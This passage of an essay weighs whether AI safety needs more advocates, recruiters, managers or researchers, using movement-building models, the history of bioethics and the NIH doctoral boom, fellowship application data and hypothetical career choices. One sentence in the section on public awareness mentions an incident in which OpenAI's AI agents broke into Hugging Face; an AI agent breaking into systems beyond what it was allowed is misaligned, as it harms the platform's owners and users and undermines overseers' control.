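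AI safety now has much more research to show people, so a lack of credible work probably limits its growth less than it used to. New results can still attract people, but more work similar to what already exists may not. Curing a disease, for example, will impress outsiders more than doubling the spending on the search for a cure.

In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and that doubling their size may do much less than double their value. For some problems the ideal community might be quite small, with most of the people best placed to contribute but few others, which describes a research field better than a mass movement.

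### Sempere and Trammell's model

Cotton-Barratt's model has no money in it. Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, asked how a movement should divide both its money and its people over time. Money can earn interest, pay for direct work or pay for recruiting. Members can do direct work, recruit, or take ordinary jobs and donate their earnings. These quantities determine the best plan:

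- r is the return on invested money.
- d is the share of members who leave or die each year.
- γ is the yearly growth in what a worker can produce.
- η measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. At 0 it never does, and at 1 each doubling of direct work adds the same amount.
- δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future, including the yearly risk that it loses its money, abandons its values or is overtaken by a catastrophe.

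The main result applies to patient movements, which Sempere and Trammell define as those where δ < r − γη. With a return r of 6%, productivity growth γ of 2% and an η of 1, a movement is patient if δ is below 4%.

A patient movement should eventually stop growing, with constant shares of its members recruiting and doing direct work. Its spending on the two activities keeps growing exponentially, but at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. If members are scarce and money can attract them, it goes to recruiting, which Sempere and Trammell call a "Ponzi-esque" state. Otherwise it goes to direct work. Hardly any members should still be earning money to donate, because the movement will already have plenty of it.

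In Sempere and Trammell's model, the movement stops growing because recruiting is assumed to get steadily harder while a fixed share of members leaves each year. Suppose 10% leave each year and the number of recruits is ten times the square root of the membership. A movement of 2,500 gains 500 people and loses 250. At 10,000 it gains 1,000 and loses 1,000, so it stays at that size. If every recruiter could always find one more person, or if more money could always buy more recruits, the movement could grow forever and recruiting would be more attractive. Sempere acknowledged that nobody had established which assumption fits real movements.

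The result also depends on the model's setup. In a March 2021 draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, Sempere had found that almost all active members should eventually do the same thing, either recruiting or direct work. When wages and productivity grew together, the choice depended on whether the membership would grow on its own faster than (r − δ)/η. According to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected that the membership would shrink if left alone, which would favour direct work.

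Neither version is much use to a field with a deadline. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI ends the movement's work has a δ of at least 10%, so the condition for patience fails. Sempere and Trammell also left out the possibility of the movement reducing such a risk, which is the purpose of AI safety. Michael Dickens pointed out in a comment that donors, like members, can leave, and Trammell agreed that allowing for this would make it more plausible that a movement is impatient. A year later, effective altruists lost the money they had expected from FTX.

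### Scholars who were ready before the commissions

Early recruits can be valuable to a field when demand for their expertise arrives suddenly, as it did in bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most American doctors didn't want to spend time on. According to Open Philanthropy's history, theologians, philosophers and others began to study these questions full time. When government commissions and courts took up the questions in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars had done enough work to be the recognised experts.

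Foundations had paid for much of the preparation. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Some of the institute's early staff wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the most influential documents in the field.

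The demand then grew faster than anyone could have trained people to meet it, so a recruiter who had waited for it to grow would have been several years too late. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one, and their teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* because doctors hadn't written a rival textbook. In a survey published in 1983, 4.3% of larger hospitals had an ethics committee. A presidential commission encouraged others to set them up, and by 1985 the figure was 60%.

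Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the history, estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million and probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says it is hard to be sure. He also thinks the funders were lucky. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. People are also unlikely to write the history of a field that trained scholars for a commission that never met.

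### Can newcomers still catch up?

In March 2026, readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued about whether new AI safety researchers still have years to prepare, as bioethicists did. One commenter guessed that half of the coming year's newcomers might never catch up with AI systems, and concluded that recruiters should already give lower priority to people at the earliest stages.

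The commenter who said that recruits often become useful within a year conceded that short timelines are a problem for programmes aimed at school pupils, but another had seen even some pupils become useful that quickly. Someone else pointed out that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The sceptic agreed that nobody needs five years of experience, but expected that people without some minimum understanding of AI safety would soon be no better than an AI agent at managing teams of agents.

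These reports describe people who succeeded, and nobody has published figures on how long a typical recruit takes. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material before he helped teach a programming course at Redwood Research, which led to an internship there, but he had already learned practical machine learning from a researcher at university. Marius Hobbhahn began research about seven years after someone gave him *Superintelligence*. An advocate who expects research to be useful for only a few more years should therefore look for people like Nadeau, who already have most of the skills.

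The sceptic accepted that the argument applies much less to work on policy and communication. AI may be able to write a good briefing before ministers are willing to take its advice. That strengthens the case for recruiting in general, but not for recruiting researchers.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI agents have already beaten people at some safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Results are scored on a scale from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. For comparison, Anthropic says two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods.

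The Decoder reported that the two researchers reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and started from deliberately vague suggestions, reached 0.97 in five more days. The Decoder also reported that the gain disappeared in production.

In a later experiment that was closer to everyday work, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 propose remedies for alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, the automated research had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agents mostly refined methods from the research literature. For example, 98% of their proposals to stop the model from flattering users used a single published technique.

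In both experiments the agents could measure their progress with a score. Recruiting someone who would spend three years tuning known methods against a benchmark is now a poor use of an advocate's time. It is much more useful to recruit someone who can choose which problem to work on, or notice that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues say that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so agents that take over the well-defined problems could free researchers to pursue the others.

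It is harder to tell how much faster research as a whole has become. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also objected that AI research could accelerate a great deal before AI can do all of it. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued, in a personal capacity, that counting lines of code doesn't settle the matter either. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and AI can't speed that half up, instant code would only double the pace of research.

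AI may also speed up work on AI capabilities without speeding up safety research. A newly recruited safety researcher would then have less time to contribute and be no more productive.

Recruiting is worth more if AI helps researchers and less if it replaces them. In the earlier four-year example, half a recruit of half the advocate's quality returned only 0.75 years of the advocate's work. If AI doubles every researcher's output each year, the recruit's three years are worth 2, 4 and 8 times the advocate's first year, and the return rises to 3.5. If AI can also do the recruit's whole job from the third year onwards, only the first of the recruit's years counts, and the return falls to 0.5. The higher figure assumes that extra research is still worth as much when the field produces eight times as much of it, which is unlikely.

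Even a recruit who runs out of time may leave something useful behind. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can later hand unfinished lines of research to AI researchers. Without such starting points, people would have to rely more on AI's judgement about what to study. This is a reason to recruit a few people with unusual ideas even if they can't finish the work, but it doesn't justify a large programme whose graduates all work on the same well-known methods.

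## How to tell whether a field needs more advocates or more researchers

Two funders who agree about how much time a field has left may still disagree about whether to pay for a recruiter or a researcher, because they differ on what the field lacks. A recruiter can help if good posts are empty because few capable people have heard of the problem. But if fellowships already reject people they would like to train, another recruiter mostly adds to the number of rejected applicants.

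### Five steps for finding the shortage

A funder can look for the shortage like this:

1. Count the people in each role, in full-time equivalents. Keep recruiters apart from policy advocates, and senior researchers apart from beginners.
2. Follow the pipeline from first interest to paid work. At each stage, find out how many people are waiting, how many places exist and how many of those places are empty.
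3. Work out which input holds back the next stage. It could be interested people, skilled people, mentors, managers, jobs, money or good questions.
4. Estimate what one more person in each role would add, given those answers, and divide by what that person would cost.
5. Do it again next year, because removing one shortage usually uncovers another.

In a hypothetical field, 900 people a year finish an introductory course. Of these, 200 are ready for a research fellowship, but there are only 50 places. Forty-five fellows finish and look for research jobs. The field's organisations have money for 30 new posts, but their senior researchers have time to supervise only 15 newcomers, so 15 fellows find jobs.

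The longest queue is for fellowships, with 150 capable people waiting. But if a funder paid for 50 more places, about 90 fellows a year would compete for the same 15 jobs, and the number of researchers wouldn't increase. It wouldn't increase if a recruiter brought 100 more people into the course, either. A senior researcher who could supervise three newcomers would make three more jobs possible, besides doing research. If ten of these senior researchers joined, the field could supervise 45 newcomers but pay only 30, so it would then be short of money.

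Employers can tell a funder much of what it needs to know for the third step. The funder can ask them how many of last year's rejected applicants they would have hired with more money, and how many with more supervisors. If the answer to both is none, the employers are short of qualified people.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Good posts stay empty for months | Too few qualified people, so recruit more | The employer may pay badly, want a rare mix of skills or hire too slowly |
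| Programmes reject people they would like to train | Too few mentors or places, so add senior researchers or managers | The same people may get places elsewhere |
| Capable people have never heard of the problem | Too few advocates | They might not have joined anyway |
| Outsiders know the field but see no credible work in it | Too little good research | They may dislike the field for other reasons |
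| Trained people leave for other work | Too few jobs or too little money | They may have found the work dull |
| Money goes unspent | Too few projects, or too few people to judge them | The funder may have ruled out good projects |
| Each post attracts hundreds of applicants | Very little without knowing how many qualify | It looks like a surplus of people |
| Researchers far outnumber advocates | Nothing without knowing how much each contributes | It looks like a shortage of advocates |

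### Hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead its organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, yet some posts in the field stay open for months.

An employer can receive many applications and still have few capable candidates. Suppose ten of the 670 applicants could do the job, and a quick look at each CV lets through eight of them along with 5% of the rest, which is 33 people. Only about one in five interviewees could then do the job, and those few may have other offers. Recruiters in the field also complain about applicants whose CVs match the advertisement suspiciously well but who can't discuss the experience they list.

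Low acceptance rates are just as hard to interpret. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which draws on about three years of writing about hiring in the field, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but people apply to several. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships has a 26% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent. The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they aren't rejecting many excellent candidates.

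Employers may be causing some of the shortage. One employer interviewed routinely found at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready for the next stage. Others would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Unlike people still looking for work, the employer with 20 promising candidates has no obvious reason to blame the hiring process.

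Work test results would help answer this question. If several people pass and only one gets a job, the field is short of posts. If nobody passes, either the field is short of skilled applicants or the test is bad. An employer can check the test by giving it to people who already do the job well.

### What one more recruit adds when the places are full

A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can supervise, pay and give useful work in a year. While there is room, a good recruit adds all of their own research. Once qualified applicants outnumber places, each recruit displaces another applicant and adds only the difference between their own research and what that applicant would have done.

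About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of the MATS fellowship, and about 600 reached the last stage (MATS, 2026). The programme made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Suppose all 183 were good enough, the programme can rank them perfectly, and the weakest person with an offer would do two years of useful research. If an advocate persuades someone to apply who would do three years, that person takes the last place and the field gains one year instead of three. If the new applicant is only as good as the person they displace, the field gains nothing.

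In three earlier rounds, information from MATS applications explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings. A programming test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so applications may be better at separating strong candidates from clearly unsuitable ones than these figures suggest, but selection among the 183 may be closer to random.

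If it is a lottery, one more qualified applicant changes the expected total by:

Gain = (120 ÷ 184) × (recruit's research − average research of the others)

An average recruit again adds nothing. If the recruit would do five years and the others 2.5 each, the gain is about 1.6 years. An advocate recruiting for a full programme should therefore look for people much better than its usual applicants.

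Displaced people don't always leave the field, however. Someone who misses a place at MATS may take one at a second fellowship, displacing a third person, who goes to a programme with an unfilled place. The field then has one more researcher. The gain from a recruit depends on whether there is an unfilled place somewhere along the chain, so the reports of fellowships with unfilled places matter a great deal. But such a place helps only if the displaced person meets the programme's standard and hears about the opening in time.

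A new mentor adds more than a new applicant when a programme is full. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that the programme places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. In the example with perfect ranking, one more mentor would let in 1.2 people from the waiting list, who would each do slightly less than two years of research. Together they would add a little over two years, compared with one year from the strong applicant. The mentor gives up some research time to supervise them, but can supervise more fellows in the next round.

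### The American doctoral boom

American biomedical science shows what can happen when a field trains more researchers than it has jobs for. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, grew from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. Universities used much of the new money to take on graduate students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts).

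Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) found in *Are Graduate Students Rational?* that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' pay, relative to other careers open to the same graduates, went with a 3.4% rise in doctoral enrolment. Each additional student place that the NIH paid for brought in about one additional student in the same year. Students responded to the job market as it was when they enrolled, but a doctorate typically took more than five years, and many finished just as the NIH budget stopped growing. From 2006, new PhDs generally outnumbered new jobs in related work, so graduates spent longer as postdocs and their starting pay fell relative to other careers.

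Competition for NIH grants didn't ease even while funding was growing. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, report that the yearly number of grants rose by 47% between the mid-1990s and 2003, but applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%. Admissions to biomedical PhD programmes rose by 23% in five years. Postdocs stayed longer in their posts, with no significant change in how much each published, although more postdocs could still have published more in total.

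The NIH's budget lost 22% of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* compares the five years ending in 2003 with the five years ending in 2015. The number of people applying for grants rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000, while the number who received one stayed at about 27,500. An applicant's chance of winning at least one grant in five years therefore fell from 46% to 31%.

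Students and postdocs do much of the work in American laboratories, so a professor with a new grant wanted a student immediately, whether or not anyone would want a trained scientist six years later. *The writing on the wall* also blames universities for competing by hiring more investigators, building more laboratories and attracting more trainees, as if growth would continue.

The extra training wasn't all wasted. *From goal to outcome* describes how the number of life science PhDs working in the United States quadrupled over about fifty years without a matching rise in university posts, and how biotechnology companies hired many of these PhDs. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed people who won prestigious fellowships in 1992–94 and found that more of them ended up in industry than in tenured research posts.

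In 2014 four prominent biologists proposed several reforms to US biomedical research, including training fewer PhD students. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* recounts that about 30 scientific leaders then agreed with them about the problems but not the solutions, and that the proposed cut in student numbers was especially controversial.

AI safety could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Mentors like having fellows to help with their research, so their requests for more fellows don't show that there will be jobs for them afterwards. The field also gets most of its philanthropic money from one funder, Coefficient Giving, and could shrink quickly if that funder changed its mind. The closest industry that could employ surplus AI safety researchers is the one building more powerful AI, and some recruits end up doing harm by working there.

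But AI safety can correct course sooner, because its fellowships last months instead of years. Kairos thinks its most promising participants now start doing useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it expected when it began in 2024. A funder who sees jobs becoming scarce can therefore cut next year's places before many more people train for jobs they won't get.

### Does the central task need the bigger team?

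Some people try to settle the question by comparing headcounts. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US government. In 2025 he searched the websites of organisations working on American AI governance, with some help from LinkedIn, and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time policy advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees, fieldbuilders and his own ten staff, who he thought would soon need other jobs because funders had turned his organisation down.

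Green-Lowe argued that the largest team should do the work closest to the goal. A thousand builders with a large plot of land should have a surveyor, because better plans help all of them, but two builders will finish only a couple of houses however good the plans are, so they don't need one. Similarly, research on AI policy helps only if an advocate brings it to somebody with power.

Green-Lowe sorted the work by its distance from the goal, which he took to be changing the incentives of AI companies. Legislators and regulators can change those incentives directly. Advocates, who persuade them, are one step away, and people who help the advocates by drafting bills are two. Comments on other people's proposals are three steps away, and general papers on AI risk are four. He thought most research was of this last kind, and that work at each additional step is worthwhile only if a much bigger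 team is working closer to the goal.

He also allowed for researchers who do some lobbying. If 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as full-time advocates, they add the equivalent of ten advocates, and the ratio is still almost three to one. He had also seen the need for advocates himself. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

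These are good reasons to think that policy advocates were scarce, but the rule about the central task isn't reliable, because a central task may not need most of the people. Flying is an airline's central task, yet two pilots fly an airliner that dozens of other people maintain, load and guide.

A simple model shows what is missing. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that:

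Output = A^α × R^β

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the number of advocates rises by 1%, and β is the same for researchers. One more advocate adds about α × output ÷ A, and one more researcher adds about β × output ÷ R. The best division of a fixed number of people makes these two amounts equal, because otherwise moving somebody from one job to the other would raise output. Setting them equal gives:

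A ÷ R = α ÷ β

The best ratio of advocates to researchers is therefore the ratio of the two exponents, and a headcount gives no information about either exponent. Green-Lowe counted 258.25 people, and the model would divide them like this:

| α ÷ β | Best number of advocates | Best number of researchers | Value of one more advocate, in researchers, at the 2025 headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 172 | 86 | 7.3 |
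| 1 | 129 | 129 | 3.6 |
| 1/2 | 86 | 172 | 1.8 |
| 1/4 | 52 | 207 | 0.9 |
| 1/6 | 37 | 221 | 0.6 |

The 2025 division was right if α ÷ β is about 0.28. Green-Lowe uses the surveyor example to argue, in effect, that α is larger than β. Someone who thinks a badly designed law would be worse than no law will probably choose a higher β.

Even a lopsided ratio may reduce output less than it seems to. If α and β are both 0.5, moving 73 researchers into advocacy would raise total output by about 22%, assuming they were all as good at lobbying as at research. Green-Lowe himself thought that many researchers lack the temperament for lobbying.

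In the model, a field uses up its research each year, but a good paper from 2023 can still help an advocate in 2026. Green-Lowe complained that many policy proposals had never reached Congress. If so, the field already had years of research that more advocates could have used without any new researchers. A funder could check this by asking advocates which meetings went badly because they lacked an answer, and which finished proposals they had no time to present.

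This reasoning doesn't apply directly to recruiters. Policy advocates put existing research to use, so the numbers of advocates and researchers belong in the same formula. Recruiters increase the number of researchers in later years, so the best number of recruiters depends on how many newcomers the field can take. If it can take 20 a year and each recruiter brings in two who would otherwise have stayed away, the eleventh recruiter adds nobody, whether the field has 50 researchers or 500. The best number of recruiters also falls towards zero as a deadline approaches, while the best number of policy advocates may rise.

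### Where AI safety is short in 2026

AI safety trains far more people for research than for other work. The forecast for 2026 is about 2,000 fellows in roughly 20 research programmes and 300 in seven programmes for other work, such as journalism, government and starting organisations. This ratio of nearly seven to one is no better as evidence than Green-Lowe's, and the queues are more informative than either ratio.

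Interested people are no longer scarce. The latest round of SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors, received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier (Kairos, 2026). Kairos expected to accept well over 500 applicants. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly.

Those who get in soon find that there are too few people to supervise them. John Teichman, who carried out MATS's hiring interviews, concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people to develop junior ones, even where they have money, so they hire only people who can work almost alone. AI makes this worse because beginners often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A reader of Arb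 Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp similarly said that the field's research capacity depends mostly on people who can choose and lead good projects.

The other shortage is of generalists, who run programmes, manage people, organise events and start organisations. Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that this was now the field's biggest gap. They reported that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may get hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements. An extreme case is the policy fellowship that attracted thousands of applicants but few people qualified to help run it.

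Some experienced managers doubt that the gap is so large, saying that a good manager can learn what they need about AI safety in a few weeks and that employers reject such managers at the CV stage. A Kairos staff member replied that newcomers to small organisations must make strategic decisions every week, often make the wrong ones, and can take months to understand the field's priorities. Both may be right about different jobs, since a finance manager needs little knowledge of AI but someone who chooses fellows and mentors needs a lot. Employers in the field could test this by hiring ten experienced outsiders on six-month contracts and comparing them with their usual recruits.

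Employers are at least spending money on the hiring they say they need. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos has grown from three staff in January to 12 and is advertising ten posts. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertises for a recruiter to fill more than 40 posts a year so that MATS can double its team. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme that Kairos and Constellation run for generalists, had 27 participants, fewer than MATS alone wants to hire in a year.

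Grantmakers are scarce too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats an estimate that only 30 to 60 people make grants in AI safety, though they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them. Much more money may be coming. In spring 2026, prediction market odds implied an 84% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027, and by November the company had filed to do so. Many people expect its staff and early investors to give some of the proceeds to AI safety, though nobody knows how much, and the amount will depend on the share price. If the money comes, the field will need people to assess projects and others to run them.

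The weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from fieldbuilding organisations and their main funder, who are themselves looking for generalists. Researchers who can't find jobs have less opportunity to publish reports about it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found almost no public information on what policy organisations need, and no solid data on whether the field lacks founders or leaders.

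### Would the next research hire do more elsewhere?

Bergal thinks many recent research and policy hires would do more good in fieldbuilding. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, similarly says he would move "a decent number" of them into fieldbuilding if he could.

The claim is more plausible once we consider who would otherwise fill each job. Suppose a research organisation's top candidate would do one year of average research each year, and its second choice would do 0.9. If the top candidate goes elsewhere, the field loses only a tenth of a year of research annually. Now suppose a fellowship can't find anyone to run its admissions, and a competent person would add half a year of research annually by choosing better fellows. The top candidate would then do five times as much good at the fellowship,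 even though an hour of fieldbuilding is worth only half as much as an hour of research.

Whether the move helps depends on how much research the runner-up would do. If the second choice would do only 0.3 years of research, the organisation loses 0.7 when its first choice leaves, and the move does harm. 80,000 Hours says that such large gaps are common in AI safety, but Kairos and Constellation report dozens of qualified applicants for research posts. An employer can check the gap for its own posts by looking at applicants' scores from its last hiring round.

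Bergal's claim is therefore most likely to hold for junior research posts with several good applicants, and for people who can already manage a programme. It is weakest for researchers who could lead projects. Moving one of them into fieldbuilding removes a supervisor from a field that already has too few, unless their new job also includes supervising.

### Whether people still need to hear about AI risk

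Governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and hundreds of well-known academics and politicians have warned of catastrophe. Many recent applicants told Kairos that news had prompted them to apply, mentioning Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. If the news now brings in thousands of applicants, another introductory video for a general audience will probably add few researchers, though it could still serve policy advocates by building public support for regulation.

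People can know about AI risk without knowing that the field wants their skills. An experienced security engineer may have read a lot about AI but never considered working on its safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis which found that nearly half of the posts at leading AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills. Yet very few programmes train people for such work. The review also mentions a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Giving a talk to 50 people with these backgrounds may now be more useful than making a film that a million people watch.

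Even advocacy aimed at the right people will do little for the field if employers can't judge the candidates it attracts. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described questions that test whether a candidate knows the community, such as which events they have attended. Three organisations said they struggled to interpret qualifications from elsewhere. People in government and international policy said that groups of their colleagues were considering a move into the field. Advocates have evidently reached some of these professionals, so a better hiring process may now bring more of them into the field than further persuasion would.

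### The case for more researchers

A shortage of managers doesn't mean that AI safety has enough researchers. Kairos and Constellation said only that generalists are harder to find, not that they matter more.

Senior researchers are the scarcest people in the research pipeline. The field can attract them from universities and companies, or it can train juniors and wait. Cutting junior places because mentors are busy would leave fewer mentors in a few years. A funder who expects AI to need human researchers for another ten years should therefore keep some junior places, even if each new fellow adds little at first.

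Additional researchers also differ widely in how much they add. Kairos and Constellation think that they now add less than before, especially those outside the top tenth. The case for adding researchers in the top tenth is still strong. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. A field with many well-run programmes but few good questions would train people to repeat each other's work.

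A funder with money for one more post in AI safety in late 2026 should probably look first for a researcher who can lead projects and supervise others. If it can't find one, a research manager or someone to run a good programme looks more useful than another junior researcher, and much more useful than another general populariser. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so there should be more candidates for that job than for lead researcher.

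The answer could change within a year. When it announced its funding, Kairos reported that MATS had opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders and that many people were moving from research into generalist work. If enough of them stay, generalists will no longer be the scarcest people, and a funder still following the April argument would be funding more of them than the field needs.

### How one person can decide

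A person choosing between advocacy and research has to consider both which the field needs more and how much difference they would make by taking each job, which depends on their own strengths.

Sofia, a hypothetical graduate, has two job offers. In the first, as a researcher, she would do as much research each year as an average researcher does in 1.1 years. The runner-up would do 1.0 years' worth, so hiring Sofia would add 0.1. The second job is managing a training programme, which would add two years of research annually through its fellows if she ran it. Without her, the post would stay empty for months and the programme would add only one year, so she would add one year as manager. She should take the management job, even though she is a better researcher than most.

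Dele, another graduate with the same two offers, would do as much research each year as four average researchers, while the runner-up would do as much as one. By taking the research job, he would therefore add three years of average research annually. He would manage the programme only slightly better than the next candidate, which would add 0.2 years. Dele should do research, even if everyone tells him the field badly needs managers.

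Neither of them could know these numbers in advance, but both could learn something about them. After receiving an offer, a candidate can ask the employer how close the second choice was and what would happen to the post if they turned it down. Some employers will answer honestly, and it is useful to learn that an employer can't name a second choice.

People can also test their fit without a large commitment. Through a fellowship or a small paper, they can find out whether they like research and whether an experienced researcher thinks they are good at it. For fieldbuilding, 80,000 Hours suggests leading a discussion group on a course, organising one event or joining a project part time. MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided she wasn't interested in research, and later founded The Curve, a conference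 for people who disagree about AI.

Different kinds of advocacy also require different strengths. Few popularisers find a large audience, but Bergal thinks that events and training programmes can change careers without being exceptionally good. A dependable organiser who isn't a gifted writer is therefore more likely to succeed as an advocate than a fairly good writer. Versatility also helps. Jake McKinnon of 80,000 Hours says, "If you think you’d be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

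Someone who is unsure might try research first. 80,000 Hours finds that people move more easily from direct work to fieldbuilding than in the other direction, because employers outside AI safety value a published paper more than a well-run fellowship. Technical jobs also tend to pay more. But fieldbuilders often get responsibility sooner and meet more of the people who might hire them next. If only a few years remain for useful research, spending two of them keeping options open uses up much of that time. In that case, someone equally good at both should take the job that would otherwise stay empty.
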